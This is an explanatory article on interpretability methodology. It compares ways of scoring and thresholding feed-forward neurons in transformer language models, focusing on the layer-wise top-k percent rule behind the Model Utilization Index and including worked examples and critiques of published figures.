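# Comparing language models by their activated neurons: the layer-wise top-k percent threshold

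## What is a neuron in a language model, and when does it count as activated?

A language model is a neural network that takes text as a sequence of tokens (words or parts of words) and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a feed-forward block, which processes each position separately. The model's neurons are the hidden units of the feed-forward blocks. For any given token, some neurons contribute a lot to the result and many contribute almost nothing. One way to compare two models internally is to count the neurons that contribute.

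Researchers use such counts to study what benchmark scores don't show. In *Model Utility Law*, Cao, Ying and colleagues (2025) measure a model's effort by the share of its neurons that a test set activates, which they call the Model Utilization Index. They argue that a more capable model scores higher while activating a smaller share. Other researchers want to know whether two separately trained models do the same task in the same way.

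Counting activated neurons requires a definition of a neuron and a rule for when one is activated. Researchers mostly agree on the definition but not on the rule.

### One token through a feed-forward block

At each token position a transformer keeps a running list of numbers, the hidden state. Every attention module and every feed-forward block adds its output to this list, which is why interpretability researchers also call it the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the original form of the feed-forward block as

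Δh = W₂ σ(W₁h + b₁) + b₂

where h is the hidden state, W₁ and W₂ are matrices of learned weights, b₁ and b₂ are learned offsets, and σ is a simple function that acts on one number at a time. For concrete sizes, take the baseline model in Shazeer (2020), *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, whose hidden state has 768 numbers. One token then goes through the block as follows.

1. The block takes in the hidden state at that position, 768 numbers.
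2. The first matrix turns them into 3,072 numbers. Each of these is a weighted sum of the hidden state, and each has its own row of weights in W₁.
3. The activation function σ changes each of the 3,072 numbers separately. In the original transformer σ is ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones by zero.
4. The second matrix turns the 3,072 results back into 768 numbers. Each result multiplies its own column of W₂, and the block's output is the sum of all these scaled columns.
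5. The model adds the output to the hidden state, which goes on to the next layer.

A neuron is one coordinate of the vector that comes out of step 3. Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* and label each neuron by its layer and its position in the layer. A layer's width, N, is the number of neurons in it, which is 3,072 here. A neuron's row in the first matrix determines which inputs activate it, and its column in the second matrix determines what it adds to the hidden state when it is active.

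It makes sense to name individual coordinates because the activation function in step 3 acts on each one separately. A rotated set of axes would describe the same vector, but rotating before that step would change what the block computes. Barez and colleagues call axes that matter in this way a privileged basis, and they point out that the residual stream has none.

After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the final hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the model converts these scores into probabilities. Each neuron adds its column to the running state, so multiplying that column by the unembedding matrix shows approximately which tokens the neuron makes more or less likely. One common way of scoring neurons uses this approximation.

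### Gates and experts

Most current models have changed the block in a way that matters for counting. In a gated unit each neuron has two rows of input weights instead of one. The first gives a gate value, after the activation function; the second, the "up" row, gives a plain weighted sum. The neuron's value is the product of the two:

s = SiLU(W_gate h) × (W_up h)

with the multiplication done neuron by neuron, after which a third matrix, W_down, takes the place of W₂. This version, with the smooth function SiLU as the gate, goes by the name SwiGLU. Shazeer proposed it in 2020, and *The Devil is in the Condition Numbers* (2026) lists Llama 3, DeepSeek-V2, Qwen 3 and Kimi K2 among the models built on it.

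The up value can be positive or negative, so a gated neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. A negative activation pushes the hidden state in the opposite direction from a positive one. For this reason, *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) treats every gated neuron as two features, one for each sign.

Gating also changes how many neurons a model has. A gated block has three weight matrices instead of two, so Shazeer cut its width by a third, from 3,072 to 2,048, to keep the number of parameters the same. Two models with equal parameter counts can therefore differ by a third in their number of neurons because of the block type alone, and a raw count of activated neurons would partly reflect that difference.

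Everything so far describes a dense model, which computes every neuron for every token. In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer has many feed-forward blocks, called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. Some designs add shared experts that run for every token. Suppose a layer has one shared expert and 64 routed ones, each with 1,000 neurons, and the router selects six. The model then computes 7,000 neurons for that token and leaves 58,000 without a value. The share of activated neurons can be calculated with or without those 58,000 in the denominator. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025), which applies the Model Utilization Index to mixture-of-experts models, includes them by dividing by the number of neurons per expert, times the number of layers, times the total number of experts in a layer.

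### Exact zeros, and functions that lack them

With ReLU, the obvious definition of an activated neuron is one whose value is nonzero. The function is max(0, z), so a neuron whose weighted sum z is negative or zero has a value of exactly zero. Multiplying the neuron's column of the second matrix by this value gives zero, so removing the neuron for that token changes nothing. Researchers can therefore count activated neurons without a threshold.

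Smooth functions have largely replaced ReLU. SiLU (also called Swish) multiplies z by the logistic function of z, which rises from 0 to 1. GELU multiplies z by the cumulative normal distribution, which has a similar shape. Both are close to ReLU for large inputs of either sign, but both give small negative outputs when z is negative. SiLU is about −0.27 at z = −1 and about −0.03 at z = −5. It is exactly zero only at z = 0, which a weighted sum of hundreds of learned numbers almost never equals. A neuron with a negative input can also add more to the hidden state than one with a positive input, since SiLU is about −0.28 at z = −1.28 but only about 0.24 at z = 0.4. In a gated unit, the up value then scales each of these outputs up or down.

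Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) observe in *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* that methods that rely on ReLU's exact zeros often don't work on such models for this reason. A few activations are still large and many are near zero, but the architecture sets no cutoff for what counts as near zero.

Some recent models still have a natural cutoff at zero. Several of Nvidia's Nemotron models use squared ReLU, which keeps the exact zeros, and *BitSparse* (2026) reports that about 93 percent of the feed-forward activations in Nemotron-H-8B are exactly zero. Comparing such a model with a Llama or Qwen model by counting nonzero neurons would make little sense, because Llama and Qwen use SwiGLU and nearly every one of their neurons would count as activated.

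So researchers have to choose the threshold themselves, and their choices differ considerably. *Soft Reasoning* (2025) counts a LLaMA neuron as activated if its gate value exceeds zero. *Blessing of Multilinguality* (2025) counts any positive activation value because SwiGLU is "ReLU-like", though SwiGLU shares only ReLU's general shape and not its exact zeros. *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language* (2025) judges a neuron by whether removing it moves the model's output embedding by more than a set distance, rather than by its activation value. It also uses "neuron" more broadly, for any single row or column of the model's parameter matrices.

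*What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) shows how much the choice of threshold matters. Wilam compared two code models, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, using three thresholds on the absolute value of each unit. The units were coordinates of the block's output, after the last matrix, rather than neurons in the usual sense, but the problem is the same. At 0.001, the threshold was so low that the active sets included every unit. At 0.1, the active sets barely distinguished a programming construct from the mere appearance of its keyword. Structure appeared at 0.5, which Wilam used from then on, although the active set in Qwen's late layers still included nearly every unit.

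### Five neurons and four cuts

The table uses a made-up layer of five gated neurons as an example. The first three columns of numbers give each neuron's gate value, up value and the product of the two. The other columns show the results of four rules, where "size" means the absolute value of the product.

| Neuron | Gate | Up | Product | Gate above 0 | Product above 0 | Size above 0.1 | Size above 0.5 |
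| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1.40 | 1.50 | 2.10 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| B | 0.70 | −2.00 | −1.40 | yes | no | yes | yes |
| C | −0.10 | −3.00 | 0.30 | no | yes | yes | no |
| D | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.04 | yes | yes | no | no |
| E | −0.02 | 0.10 | −0.002 | no | no | no | no |
| Activated | | | | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |

Under three of the rules, 60 percent of the neurons are activated, but only neuron A is activated under all three. The gate rule includes D, which has almost no effect, and leaves out C, which has a larger one. The rule based on the sign of the product leaves out B, the second-strongest neuron in the layer. Lowering the size cutoff to 0.001 makes all five neurons count as activated, while raising it to 3 leaves none.

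A fixed cut is also a problem because the values have no natural unit. If all the up weights in this layer are multiplied by ten and the output weights are divided by ten, the block computes exactly the same function, but the products are ten times larger. The count at a cut of 0.5 then goes from two to three, and the count at 0.1 from three to four. (*Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the same freedom to rescale for ungated neurons with ReLU-type functions.) Two separately trained models may therefore have different scales. The layer-wise top-k percent rule avoids this problem by ranking the neurons within a layer and keeping a fixed percentage of them.

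### Why neuron 512 has no counterpart

Neuron positions are arbitrary, so neuron 512 in layer 10 of one model need not correspond to neuron 512 in layer 10 of another. If we swap rows 7 and 512 of the first matrix, together with the matching offsets, and then swap columns 7 and 512 of the second, the block's output stays the same, because it is a sum with one term per neuron and only the order of the terms has changed. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) describes this symmetry in transformer feed-forward layers, where any reordering of the neurons gives an equivalent block. Training starts from random weights, so which position ends up with which role is a matter of chance.

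The counterpart may still exist at a different position in the other model. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) looked for such counterparts across five GPT-2 models with the same architecture and training data but different random seeds, which should make matches easier to find. They ran 100 million tokens through the models and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four. From each neuron's best correlation, they subtracted the best correlation obtained after randomly rotating the other model's layers, to account for matches that would appear anyway. This difference exceeded 0.5 for 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons in GPT2-medium, a little over one percent, and for about four percent of those in GPT2-small.

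The result here also depends on the cutoff, and Gurnee and colleagues say that no principled cutoff exists. Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, repeated the analysis on five GPT-2 Small models and found that 2.4 percent of neurons were shared at a cutoff of 0.6, 5.7 percent at 0.5, and only 11.3 percent even at 0.4, the loosest of the three.

The share of neurons that can be matched between models shrinks as the models grow. Dravid and colleagues matched neurons across different model families (Pythia, GPT-2, OPT and Qwen2.5, up to about 30 billion parameters), pairing two neurons when each was the other's most correlated neuron in the opposite model. The number of pairs grew in proportion to the total number of neurons raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. At a power of 0.6, ten times as many neurons give only about four times as many pairs. The matched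 neurons may be among the more interesting ones, but a comparison restricted to them would leave out most of both models.

Some researchers count sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained on the hidden states of one layer. It represents each state as a combination of a few entries from a large learned dictionary, and each entry is a feature.

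Features may be easier to interpret, but they do not solve the matching problem, because each model gets its own dictionary. Even two dictionaries for the same layer of the same model can have different entries. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of transcoders, a related kind of dictionary that imitates a whole feed-forward block, on one layer of Gemma 3 4B. They changed only the random seed within each pair. With a million features per dictionary, about 22,000 had a close match in the other run.

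Comparisons across architectures therefore use quantities that don't require matching individual neurons between models. The simplest is the share of a layer's neurons that are activated. For example, 300 activated neurons in a layer of 3,072 and 1,000 in a layer of 10,240 are both 9.8 percent. Another is the overlap between the sets of neurons activated by two tasks in the same model, calculated as the number of neurons in both sets divided by the number in at least one. The investigator calculates this overlap for each model and compares the results.

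Wilam's study compares active units both between two models and within one. For each of 58 Python constructs, such as a for loop, Wilam measured what fraction of the active units responded to the construct itself and not to its keyword in a string or comment. By this measure, the constructs ranked similarly in Qwen and DeepSeek, with a rank correlation of 0.64 for Python and 0.67 for 57 Rust constructs. Within Qwen, the active sets for nine Rust keywords related to types and traits had an average overlap of 0.54, compared with 0.11 for random groupings. Neither comparison requires matching units in Qwen to units in DeepSeek.

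## How is each neuron scored before a threshold is set?

Researchers rank the neurons in a layer by giving each one a numerical score. The simplest score is the neuron's activation. Most others estimate how much the neuron helped produce the token the model chose, and they differ in how much of the rest of the network they take into account.

Most of the formulas use only three symbols. For neuron i at one token position, aᵢ is its activation and vᵢ is its column in the block's output matrix, so the neuron adds aᵢvᵢ to the hidden state. The third symbol, u_y, is the row of the unembedding matrix for token y.

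### Raw activation

Score = aᵢ

One possible score is the neuron's activation, which in a gated block is the product of the gate value and the up value. An ordinary run of the model already computes it, but it doesn't account for the neuron's output vector, vᵢ. A neuron with a large activation may write a tiny vector, or one unrelated to the token.

Yu and Ananiadou (2023), in *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, compared eight ways of scoring neurons. They gave GPT2-large and Llama-7B factual prompts, used each score to pick ten feed-forward neurons per prompt, set those neurons to zero and ran the model again. Removing the ten neurons with the largest absolute activations raised the correct token's average probability from 7.1 to 8.6 percent in GPT2-large and from 21.5 to 22.9 percent in Llama-7B, although its average rank got slightly worse in Llama-7B. They attribute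 this to strongly active neurons often supporting competing tokens. Multiplying the activation by the length of vᵢ hardly helped.

Rescaling a block's weights can also change raw activations without changing the block's function. Ranking neurons within a layer removes any scale they all share, but rescaling a single neuron can still move it to the top of its layer. Such rescaling leaves the product aᵢvᵢ unchanged, so scores based on that product avoid this problem.

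### Projection onto the output token

Score = aᵢ (vᵢ · u_y)

Cao and colleagues' main score for a neuron is the amount it adds directly to the logit of a token y, the number that the model later converts into a probability. They take each token of the model's own response in turn as y. Their formula leaves out layer normalization, a rescaling step before the unembedding matrix.

The two scores can rank the same neurons very differently. In this made-up layer, the hidden state has two numbers and the produced token has u_y = (2, 1).

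| Neuron | Activation | Output column | Column · u_y | Projection | Rank by activation | Rank by projection |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4.0 | (0.1, −0.1) | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3.0 | (−0.5, 0.2) | −0.8 | −2.4 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 1.0 | (0.8, 0.4) | 2.0 | 2.0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 0.5 | (1.0, 1.0) | 3.0 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |
| 5 | −1.2 | (−0.6, −0.3) | −1.5 | 1.8 | 5 | 2 |

If we keep the top 40 percent, raw activation selects neurons 1 and 2, and projection selects neurons 3 and 5. Neuron 2 works against the token, while neuron 5 supports it because neuron 5 has a negative activation and a column that points away from the token.

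Projection also has problems, one of which is that a logit isn't a probability. *Sharing Matters* (2024) justifies the score by noting that adding aᵢvᵢ multiplies each token's unnormalized probability by the exponential of its projection. This shows which tokens a given neuron favors most, but when ranking neurons for a given token, their effects on all the other tokens matter too.

Yu and Ananiadou illustrate this with a vocabulary of four tokens whose logits are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Adding 3, 1, 1 and 1 to these logits gives the same probabilities as adding 6, 4, 4 and 4, because the second set is the first with 3 added to each number. But the projection onto the first token is 3 in the first case and 6 in the second. In the extreme case, a neuron that raised every logit equally would score highly for every token without changing any probabilities.

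Negative scores can also be misleading. In the same example, subtracting 6, 2, 2 and 2 from the four logits gives the fourth token a projection of −2, but its probability rises from 0.64 to 0.67 because the first token's logit falls by more. Ranking neurons from highest to lowest score also puts those that strongly suppress the produced token at the bottom, so they don't count as activated, however large their effect. Ranking by absolute value would include them, but it wouldn't separate neurons that support the token from those that suppress it.

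Yu and Ananiadou's own score deals with the other tokens by measuring the change in log probability:

Score = log p(y | h + aᵢvᵢ) − log p(y | h)

where h is the hidden state just before the block's output joins it. Zeroing the ten neurons with the highest scores cut the correct token's probability to 3.4 percent in GPT2-large and 9.2 percent in Llama-7B. A close relative of projection, the log probability that y gets from aᵢvᵢ alone, did nearly as well, at 3.6 and 10.8 percent. So projection-type scores do find neurons that matter, at least for six kinds of factual answer in two older models.

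Projection-based scores still miss neurons that act through later layers. Yu and Ananiadou call the neurons that directly promote the answer "value neurons", and those that help activate them "query neurons". Zeroing 1,000 query neurons in the shallower layers cut the correct token's probability by about 95 percent in both models, compared with about 1 percent for 1,000 random neurons. Yet few of the query neurons had output vectors related to the answer. A layer-wise rule also selects neurons in the early layers, where projection reveals little about what they do.

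### Gradients

A gradient does take later layers into account. The score is

Score = aᵢ × ∂P(y)/∂aᵢ

where the derivative is the rate at which the probability of the output changes with the neuron's activation, traced through everything that follows. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) derives this as a first-order estimate of how much probability the output would lose if the neuron were zero.

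The estimate assumes that the probability changes linearly with the neuron's activation between zero and aᵢ. If the probability instead follows the logistic function and aᵢ is 6, zeroing the neuron would lower the probability from 0.998 to 0.5, but the curve is almost flat at 6, so the score is only 0.015.

Integrated gradients avoid this by averaging the derivative along the whole path from zero:

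Score = aᵢ ∫₀¹ ∂P(αaᵢ)/∂aᵢ dα ≈ (aᵢ/m) Σₖ ∂P((k/m)aᵢ)/∂aᵢ, for k = 1 to m

If every other neuron in the layer keeps its value, the integral equals the exact change from zeroing this one. *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021) applied the method to feed-forward neurons with m = 20 steps. Cao and colleagues use 10 steps in one of their robustness checks. Their printed formula lacks the leading factor aᵢ. Without it, the score would measure sensitivity rather than contribution, but they cite the earlier method and may have left the factor out by mistake.

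Each extra step requires another gradient computation. In *Attribution-Based Sparse Activation in Large Language Models*, Song, Yin and colleagues (2026) cite advice to use more than 50 steps, but they prefer the one-step version because it avoids the extra computation.

Scoring neurons one at a time also underrates neurons that can substitute for each other. If either of two neurons is enough to produce the token, removing one changes little, so both score near zero even though removing both would matter. Song and colleagues found that switching off neurons in earlier layers changes the scores of neurons in later layers, sometimes enough to change their ranking. To compensate, they add to each neuron's score half the product of its absolute activation and the length of the layer's gradient vector.

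In Song and colleagues' tests, the one-step gradient score sometimes did worse than activation size. They kept only the highest-scoring neurons and attention heads and graded the models' answers on TruthfulQA, a question-answering benchmark, by BLEU, which measures overlap with reference answers. With 10 percent kept in Phi-2, the gradient score gave 15.7 and activation size gave 10.5. With half kept in Llama-3-8B, the gradient score gave 4.2, activation size 13.6 and the corrected score 24.5, compared with 26.5 for the full model. However, they wanted to know which neurons are safe to drop, and that depends more on the bottom of the ranking than on the top 0.1 percent.

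They also found that dropping the tenth of Llama-3-8B's neurons with the lowest corrected scores raised its result to 29.3. They attribute such gains to neurons with negative scores. If that is right, neurons at the bottom of a signed ranking can affect the output a good deal.

### Sums over a response

All these scores apply to one output token, and a response has many. Cao and colleagues also test a response-level score, which adds up the token scores:

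Score = Σⱼ f(i, yⱼ)

Here f is any of the token-level scores and yⱼ is the j-th token of the response. A neuron that scores 5, −5 and 0 on three tokens has a sum of 0, and one that scores 1 on each has a sum of 3. Summing therefore favors neurons that contribute steadily and can give a low score to a neuron that was decisive for a single word. *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding* instead takes the maximum over token positions, which would rank the first neuron higher.

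### Router weights in mixture-of-experts models

A mixture-of-experts layer multiplies each selected expert's output by a weight from the router, so the scores include that weight, g:

Raw activation = g aᵢ

Projection = g aᵢ (vᵢ · u_y)

Shared experts have g = 1. A neuron with an unweighted projection of 2.0 in a routed expert with a weight of 0.1 scores 0.2, below a shared-expert neuron with a projection of 0.3. This is reasonable because the router weight scales what the neuron adds to the hidden state.

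The main score in *Beyond Benchmarks* instead multiplies the router weight by the gate value and the projected output column, leaving out the up value. It can therefore count a neuron as supporting a token when the neuron actually lowers that token's logit. For example, neuron B in the earlier table of five gated neurons has a gate value of 0.70 and an up value of −2.00. If its output column has a dot product of 1 with u_y and the router weight is 1, its score is +0.70, but its actual contribution to the logit is −1.40.

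*Beyond Benchmarks* also omits the SiLU function around the gate in its equations, though that may only be shorthand. As robustness checks, it tests raw activation and a full projection, both of which include the up value.

### The same models under different scores

The layer-wise rule keeps the same number of neurons for a single token, whichever scoring method is used. The choice of method can still change the Model Utilization Index (MUI), because MUI counts the neurons that pass the threshold at least once over a whole test set. MUI is higher when the selected neurons vary more from token to token.

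Cao and colleagues' results on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, show how much this can matter. The table gives the MUI in percent.

| Model | Projection, top 0.1% | Projection, 15 per layer | Raw activation, 10 per layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vicuna-7B | 27.4 | 33.6 | 15.3 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 17.6 | 21.3 | 11.2 |
| Qwen1.5-7B-Chat | 21.3 | 25.5 | 13.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 18.0 | 18.7 | 9.1 |
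| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 17.7 | 16.0 | 19.6 |

Qwen2.5 is near the bottom with the top 0.1 percent of neurons by projection, but highest with the top 10 neurons per layer by raw activation. The top 0.1 percent is about 19 neurons per layer in Qwen2.5, so switching to 10 should have lowered its share. Gemma-2-9B is lowest by projection, at 14.6, but has no raw-activation figure.

The two columns with fixed counts make a cleaner comparison. From one to the other, the count drops from 15 neurons to 10 and the score changes from projection to raw activation. Qwen2.5 goes from the lowest MUI to the highest, while the MUI of the other four models roughly halves. The smaller count can't explain Qwen2.5's rise, so the change in score must be the cause.

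The Qwen2.5 row may contain copying errors. On the six benchmarks other than MMLU, each of its raw-activation figures is identical to one of its projection figures, three from the 15-neuron setting and three from the 0.1 percent setting, which would be an odd coincidence. The MMLU figure matches neither setting, and Cao and colleagues do remark that Qwen2.5 has a higher MUI than Llama 3.1 under activation-based scoring.

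Cao and colleagues nevertheless describe the overall trend as consistent, citing an average Spearman correlation of 0.921 between their main results and two alternatives, raw activation and integrated gradients. (A Spearman correlation compares rank orders, and 1 means the same order.) We get the same figure from their tables if we rank all 35 combinations of model and benchmark together. But every model has a much higher MUI on MMLU than on the coding test HumanEval, whichever neuron score is used, and this alone raises the correlation. If we rank only the five models within one benchmark, the correlation between projection and raw activation is 0.9 on the math benchmark GSM8K, 0.2 on MMLU and −0.4 on BIG-bench Hard. The integrated-gradients results are weaker evidence about the effect of the score, because Cao and colleagues also changed the threshold rule.

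The mixture-of-experts results keep the threshold at 0.1 percent throughout, so only the score changes. These are the MUI figures on GSM8K, in percent.

| Model | Gate-only projection (main score) | Full projection | Raw activation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 1.6 | 1.4 | 4.7 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 4.8 | 6.3 | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Lite | 4.2 | 5.4 | 2.9 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.2 | 8.3 | 5.6 |
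| DeepSeek-V2 | 6.3 | 6.3 | 5.1 |
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2 | 5.9 | 5.0 | 4.3 |

GPT-OSS-20B goes from 1.6 to 4.7 percent under raw activation, while DeepSeek-V2-Lite falls from 4.8 to 3.4. The order of the two models reverses.

*Beyond Benchmarks* states that GPT-OSS consistently has the lowest MUI among models of the same scale. This is true on all four benchmarks tested when neurons are scored by the full projection, but on none of them when neurons are scored by raw activation. Under raw activation, GPT-OSS-20B has the third-lowest MUI of the four smaller models on every benchmark, higher than both DeepSeek Lite models.

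The paper reports that the main score has a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with raw activation and 0.92 with full projection, and it treats both as evidence of consistent trends. The 0.74 comes from ranking all 24 combinations of model and benchmark together. GPT-OSS-20B supplies four of these combinations but accounts for about three quarters of the disagreement, measured by squared rank differences. The other five models keep much the same order under raw activation as under the main score, so the choice between the two matters most for GPT-OSS-20B, which the paper singles out.

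One possible explanation is that GPT-OSS has some neurons that raise the logits of nearly all tokens. Projection would select these neurons repeatedly, which would keep the MUI low, even though they barely affect the probabilities. *Beyond Benchmarks* doesn't test this. A simple check would be to subtract each neuron's average projection over the vocabulary before ranking.

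## How does the layer-wise top-k percent rule pick out activated neurons?

After scoring every neuron for every token of a response, a researcher has to decide how high a neuron's score must be for it to count as activated. The layer-wise top-k percent rule sets this cut-off separately for each layer, based on the scores in that layer. Cao and colleagues set k to 0.1 percent, which allows 14 activated neurons per layer in Llama-3.1-8B, where each layer has 14,336 neurons.

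### From scores to an index

The procedure for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 32 layers, goes as follows.

1. Score. The model answers a test problem, and every neuron gets a score for every token of the answer.
2. Sort. Within each layer, all these scores go into one list, from highest to lowest. For an answer of 100 tokens the list has 1,433,600 entries.
3. Find the cut-off. The layer's width times 0.1 percent, rounded down, is 14, so the 14th entry in the list is the cut-off.
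4. Keep. A neuron counts as activated if its score reaches the cut-off on at least one token.
5. Take the union. After repeating this for every problem in the test set, the researcher collects all the neurons that any problem activated. A neuron counts once, however many problems activated it.
6. Divide. The number of collected neurons, divided by all 458,752 neurons in the model, is the MUI.

In symbols, with N neurons in each of L layers and M test problems t₁ to t_M:

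V(l) = all scores f(i, l, yⱼ) in layer l, over every neuron i and every response token yⱼ, from high to low

η(l) = entry number ⌊k × N⌋ of V(l)

A(t) = all neurons (i, l) with f(i, l, yⱼ) ≥ η(l) for at least one token yⱼ

MUI = |A(t₁) ∪ A(t₂) ∪ … ∪ A(t_M)| / (N × L)

Here k is a fraction, so 0.1 percent is 0.001, and the half-brackets mean rounding down. The formula for the cut-off η(l) comes from Wang, Ying and colleagues (2025), in *EffiEval*, a method for replacing a large benchmark with a small subset of its problems. Four of its authors also worked on the original MUI paper, whose own formulas leave more room for interpretation. (They also differ on a detail. In the main text a score has to exceed the cut-off, and in the appendix it only has to reach it, which makes a difference of about one entry per layer.)

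The rule uses the same percentage everywhere, but the activation cut-off differs by layer and by response. Shabalin and Piotrowski, who keep a fixed number of neurons per layer, found that the smallest activation they kept grew about tenfold from the early to the late layers of Qwen 3.

### Two layers, ten neurons, three problems

Suppose a model has two layers of ten neurons each and k is 20 percent. The cut-off is then the second entry in each layer's list. The model answers the first problem with three tokens, and the scores in layer 1 are these:

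| Neuron | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 4.1 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.4 |
| 5 | −0.3 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 0.1 | −0.5 | 0.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 0.0 | 1.1 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.7 |
| 10 | −1.0 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The two highest scores are 4.1 and 3.6, so the cut-off is 3.6. Both scores belong to neuron 2, so it is the only activated neuron in the layer, although the rule could have selected two. Token 3 does not affect the result because its highest score is only 1.2.

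Say the same steps give the following sets for layer 2 and for the other two problems.

| Problem | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Neurons collected so far | MUI so far |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 3, 8 | 3 | 15% |
| 2 | 2, 6 | 3, 8 | 4 | 20% |
| 3 | 4, 6 | 8, 9 | 6 | 30% |

The MUI is 6 out of 20, or 30 percent. The problems individually activate 15, 20 and 20 percent of the neurons. Problem 2 activates four neurons but adds only one to the collection, because problem 1 had already activated the other three.

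### One cut per token or one per response?

Steps 2 and 3 treat the whole response as one list. Cao and colleagues define the list the same way, but they also call this a "token-level calculation", which could mean that each token has its own cut-off. Their formula also doesn't make clear whether "top 0.1 percent" means 0.1 percent of the layer's width or of the list, whose length is the width times the number of tokens. The table shows the result of each interpretation for the example above and for a layer of Llama-3.1-8B.

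| Interpretation | Activated in the example | Most neurons per layer, 100 tokens | Most neurons per layer, 1,000 tokens |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One cut per token, at 0.1% of the width | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7 | 1,400 | 14,000 |
| One cut per response, at 0.1% of the width | 2 | 14 | 14 |
| One cut per response, at 0.1% of the list | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8 | 1,433 | 14,336 |

When the cut is applied to each token separately, every token adds its own 14 neurons, so a model that writes long answers can activate far more neurons than one that writes short answers. Taking 0.1 percent of the list has a similar effect on the total, but the tokens are ranked against each other, so some add many neurons and others add none.

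A cut per response at 0.1 percent of the width removes this advantage, but it makes the result depend on very few tokens. In a 500-token answer, the 14 entries can come from at most 14 tokens, so at least 486 tokens have no effect on which neurons count as activated in that layer. Tokens with longer rows in the unembedding matrix also tend to get larger projection scores and take more of the 14 places. A cut per token avoids this problem, because scaling all of a token's scores by the same amount doesn't change their order.

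The published descriptions suggest that the rule makes one cut per response, at 0.1 percent of the layer's width. Wang and colleagues say that they follow Cao and colleagues. Their formula sorts the scores of all neurons and output tokens in a layer and takes entry ⌊k × N⌋, where N depends on the layer's width and not on the number of tokens. *Beyond Benchmarks* calls the measurement "case-level, rather than token-level". *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) uses the same construction with a fixed count. It pools the scores of all response tokens and takes the top five in each layer, which gives one set of neurons per question.

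The "token-level" remark also fits this interpretation. Cao and colleagues make it when contrasting the usual list with the list of response-level scores, which has only one entry per neuron. They probably mean that the entries in the usual list are scores for individual tokens, not that each token has its own list.

The published values support the same conclusion. On the coding test HumanEval, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has an MUI of 1.5 percent, which is about 215 neurons per layer. If every token had its own cut, 15 tokens with no neurons in common would be nearly enough to reach that number. The 164 answers must contain thousands of tokens, and the projection score ranks neurons differently for different tokens. It would be very surprising if the neurons selected for all those tokens fell within the same 215 per layer.

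Reasoning models provide another check because they write much longer answers. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B has the same layers and widths as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but Cao and colleagues let it write up to 8,192 tokens instead of 1,024. If longer answers activated more neurons, its MUI should be clearly higher. It is lower on four of six benchmarks (1.1 against 1.5 percent on HumanEval, for example), equal on one, and higher only on the math benchmark GSM8K, at 3.9 against 3.5 percent. Cao and colleagues also found no significant difference in MUI between longer and shorter test samples, but this is weaker evidence because a small test can easily miss a difference.

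These results rule out 0.1 percent of the list less firmly, because a shared cut could keep selecting the same few high-scoring neurons. When Cao and colleagues replace the 0.1 percent rule with a fixed count of 15 neurons per layer on MMLU, the MUI barely changes in Llama-3.1, where 0.1 percent of the width is 14. It rises in Vicuna-7B, where 0.1 percent is 11, and falls in Qwen2.5-7B, where it is 18. We would expect this if the rule meant 0.1 percent of the width. If it meant 0.1 percent of the list, it would keep hundreds or thousands of entries per response, and switching to 15 should have lowered every MUI value sharply. This argument assumes that the 15 neurons are also selected per response. If they were selected per token, the two rules would keep similar numbers of entries, and the comparison would be weak evidence.

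The code would settle the question, and Cao and colleagues say it is in the GitHub repository ALEX-nlp/MUI-Eval. Based on the papers, one cut per response at 0.1 percent of the width is by far the most likely interpretation, and the calculations below assume it.

Applying the cut per token or per response can affect the results. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Signal When They're Right?*, keep the 500 highest-scoring neurons across all layers for each token and take the union over the response, so the number of activated neurons grows with the response's length. Using 64 answers by a Qwen3-4B model to each problem in a mathematics competition, they found that correct answers activated substantially fewer neurons than incorrect ones, even at the same number of tokens. When they kept only the 2,000 highest-scoring neurons of the whole response, correct and incorrect answers became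 harder to tell apart. Cao and colleagues, whose rule has a much tighter limit, found no significant difference in MUI between correct and incorrect answers. The models and tasks differ, but a limit per response may hide a difference that a cut per token would reveal.

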